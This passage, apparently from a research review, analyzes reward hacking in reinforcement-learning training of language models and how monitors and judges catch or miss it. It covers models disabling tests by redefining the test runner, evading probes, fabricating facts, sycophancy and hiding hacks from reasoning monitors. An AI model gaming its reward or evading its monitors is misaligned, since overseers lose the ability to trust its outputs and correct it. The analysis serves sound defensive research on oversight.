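The solvers gained almost nothing from this training. Training with the 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of the smaller solver's answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, but the solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger solver's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the problem for that solver was the judge's verdicts. The smaller solver showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

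AUROC also left much of the variation in the fooled fraction unexplained. Two judges from different families, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, had similar AUROCs of 0.842 and 0.829, but the smaller solver's fooled fractions late in training were 0.67 and 0.85, respectively. A fixed test can probably identify a much weaker judge but not rank two good ones.

These judges failed to spot honest-looking errors in mathematics. Experiments that add a monitor to a reward with a known loophole provide more direct evidence about misbehavior.

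### Penalizing or discarding flagged work

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose tests the model could disable by redefining the function that runs them. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. They compared two uses for a monitor's flags: a penalty, which lowers the reward of flagged outputs, and screening, which discards those outputs so that they have no effect on the update.

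They also compared several monitors. A perfect monitor used the true labels, and simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy used the same labels with some flipped at random. The realistic monitors were a probe trained on other data and a judge based on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both with cut-offs set for a 5% false alarm rate.

With ordinary penalties from the probe or the judge, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as these realistic monitors, even where the realistic monitor had been more accurate before training. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of errors. The model can't learn anything from random errors, but a monitor that consistently misses one style of exploit rewards that style every time.

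The choice between a penalty and screening involved a trade-off. Screening with a probe completely prevented the trained model from shifting its internal states in ways that lowered the probe's score. Some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with the judge. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers. (A weak penalty failed in Jiang and colleagues' experiments for a simpler reason, which was that cheating still paid.)

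More capable judges worked better in training, although all the judges had done about equally well on fixed examples beforehand. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3. Letting the judge reason improved results with Qwen3 but worsened them with GLM 5.1, so reasoning isn't a reliable fix here either.

### How false alarms change the reward for honest work

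The rewards in this experiment are simple enough to work out by hand. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. Assume that all code compiles and every hack passes the tests. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem, $f$ the false alarm rate, $h$ the share of hacks flagged, and $\lambda$ the penalty as a multiple of 3. The expected rewards are

$$\text{honest: } 0.5 + 3p - 3\lambda f, \qquad \text{hack: } 3.5 - 3\lambda h.$$

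The model initially solves about 20% of the standard problems, so without a monitor an honest attempt earns 1.10 on average. At $\lambda = 1$, a 5% false alarm rate lowers this to 0.95. The loss of 0.15 is a quarter of the 0.60 that the model earned for solving problems. On problems it solves only 5% of the time, false alarms cancel the expected benefit of trying. They also make the reward noisier, because a correct solution that triggers the monitor earns no more than a wrong one that doesn't.

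Honest work earns more than hacking when

$$\lambda(h - f) > 1 - p.$$

With $p = 0.20$, $f = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$, the monitor must therefore flag more than 85% of hacks. Doubling the penalty lowers the requirement to 45%, but false alarms then reduce the average reward for honest work by 0.30, half of what it earned for solving problems. On the easiest set of problems, where the model initially solves 49%, flagging 56% of hacks is enough even at the original penalty. Wong and colleagues found that, without any monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest.

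With a simulated monitor that is 90% accurate and a solving rate of 35%, the formula gives an average reward of 0.80 for hacking and 1.25 for honest attempts, matching the figures Wong and colleagues report. With a monitor that is 70% accurate, it gives 1.40 for hacking and 0.65 for honest attempts. Hacking then gets the higher average reward, so a realistic monitor that does no better than the 70% one is doing badly.

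Screening, which discards flagged outputs instead of penalizing them, does less harm to honest outputs but needs a monitor that misses very few hacks. With a 5% false alarm rate, it discards one honest output in 20 and leaves the average reward of the rest at 1.10. If ten of the 16 outputs for a problem are hacks and the monitor catches nine, a penalty brings the average reward of the ten down to 0.80, below that of honest outputs. Screening removes the nine but leaves the last with its full reward of 3.5, so training strongly favors that hack and does nothing to discourage the others.

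### Choosing a detector for training

A detector's catch rate matters most on exploits that appear during training, which a test set made beforehand may not contain. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies with a reward it could exploit by making up facts. Their probe caught 68% of these exploits in the probe's own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking spread. A developer can measure this drop by periodically labeling a sample of new outputs, and can stop the run or retrain the detector if the drop grows.

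Wong and colleagues recommend a low cut-off, despite the extra false alarms. In the biography experiment, the original judge gave no protection against fabrication. A more capable judge with a lower cut-off, combined with easier prompts, cut the fabrication rate by 86 points, while the better probe design cut it by only 9. In a second experiment, on sycophantic medical answers, similar changes lowered the rate of sycophancy under both kinds of monitor to that of a model trained without the loophole.

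*OS-Themis* (2026), which trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, recommends that a critic give up some recall for higher precision once recall is adequate. This appears to contradict the earlier advice mostly because the *OS-Themis* critic flags successes rather than hacks. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed. If a critic accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, 69% of its rewards go to real successes. If it accepts 80% of successes and 5% of failures, that share rises to 80%. Accepting a failure corresponds to missing a hack, so both recommendations aim to reward bad work less often, even if some good work goes unrewarded.

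It is harder to measure whether a detector's errors follow a pattern than to count them. One test that takes little compute is to sample many versions of the same exploit and keep the one the detector scores as least suspicious. If the detector's errors are mostly noise, scoring that version again with a differently worded prompt should expose it. If the low score persists, a model in training could find and repeat that version. A second judge may not be enough for this test. In Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against.

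A detector that reads written reasoning also depends on that reasoning staying informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To find out whether a detection objective was worth adding, a developer would have to train two overseers that differ only in that objective, use each to train the same model, and compare the results on hidden tests or human checks. The same comparison would be useful for a detector attached to a frozen reward model, since a detector that separates existing exploits well may not do so for new ones. Wang and colleagues' pair of judges comes closest to this design, but their added objective rewarded good reasons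 for a preference, and a language model scored the outcome.
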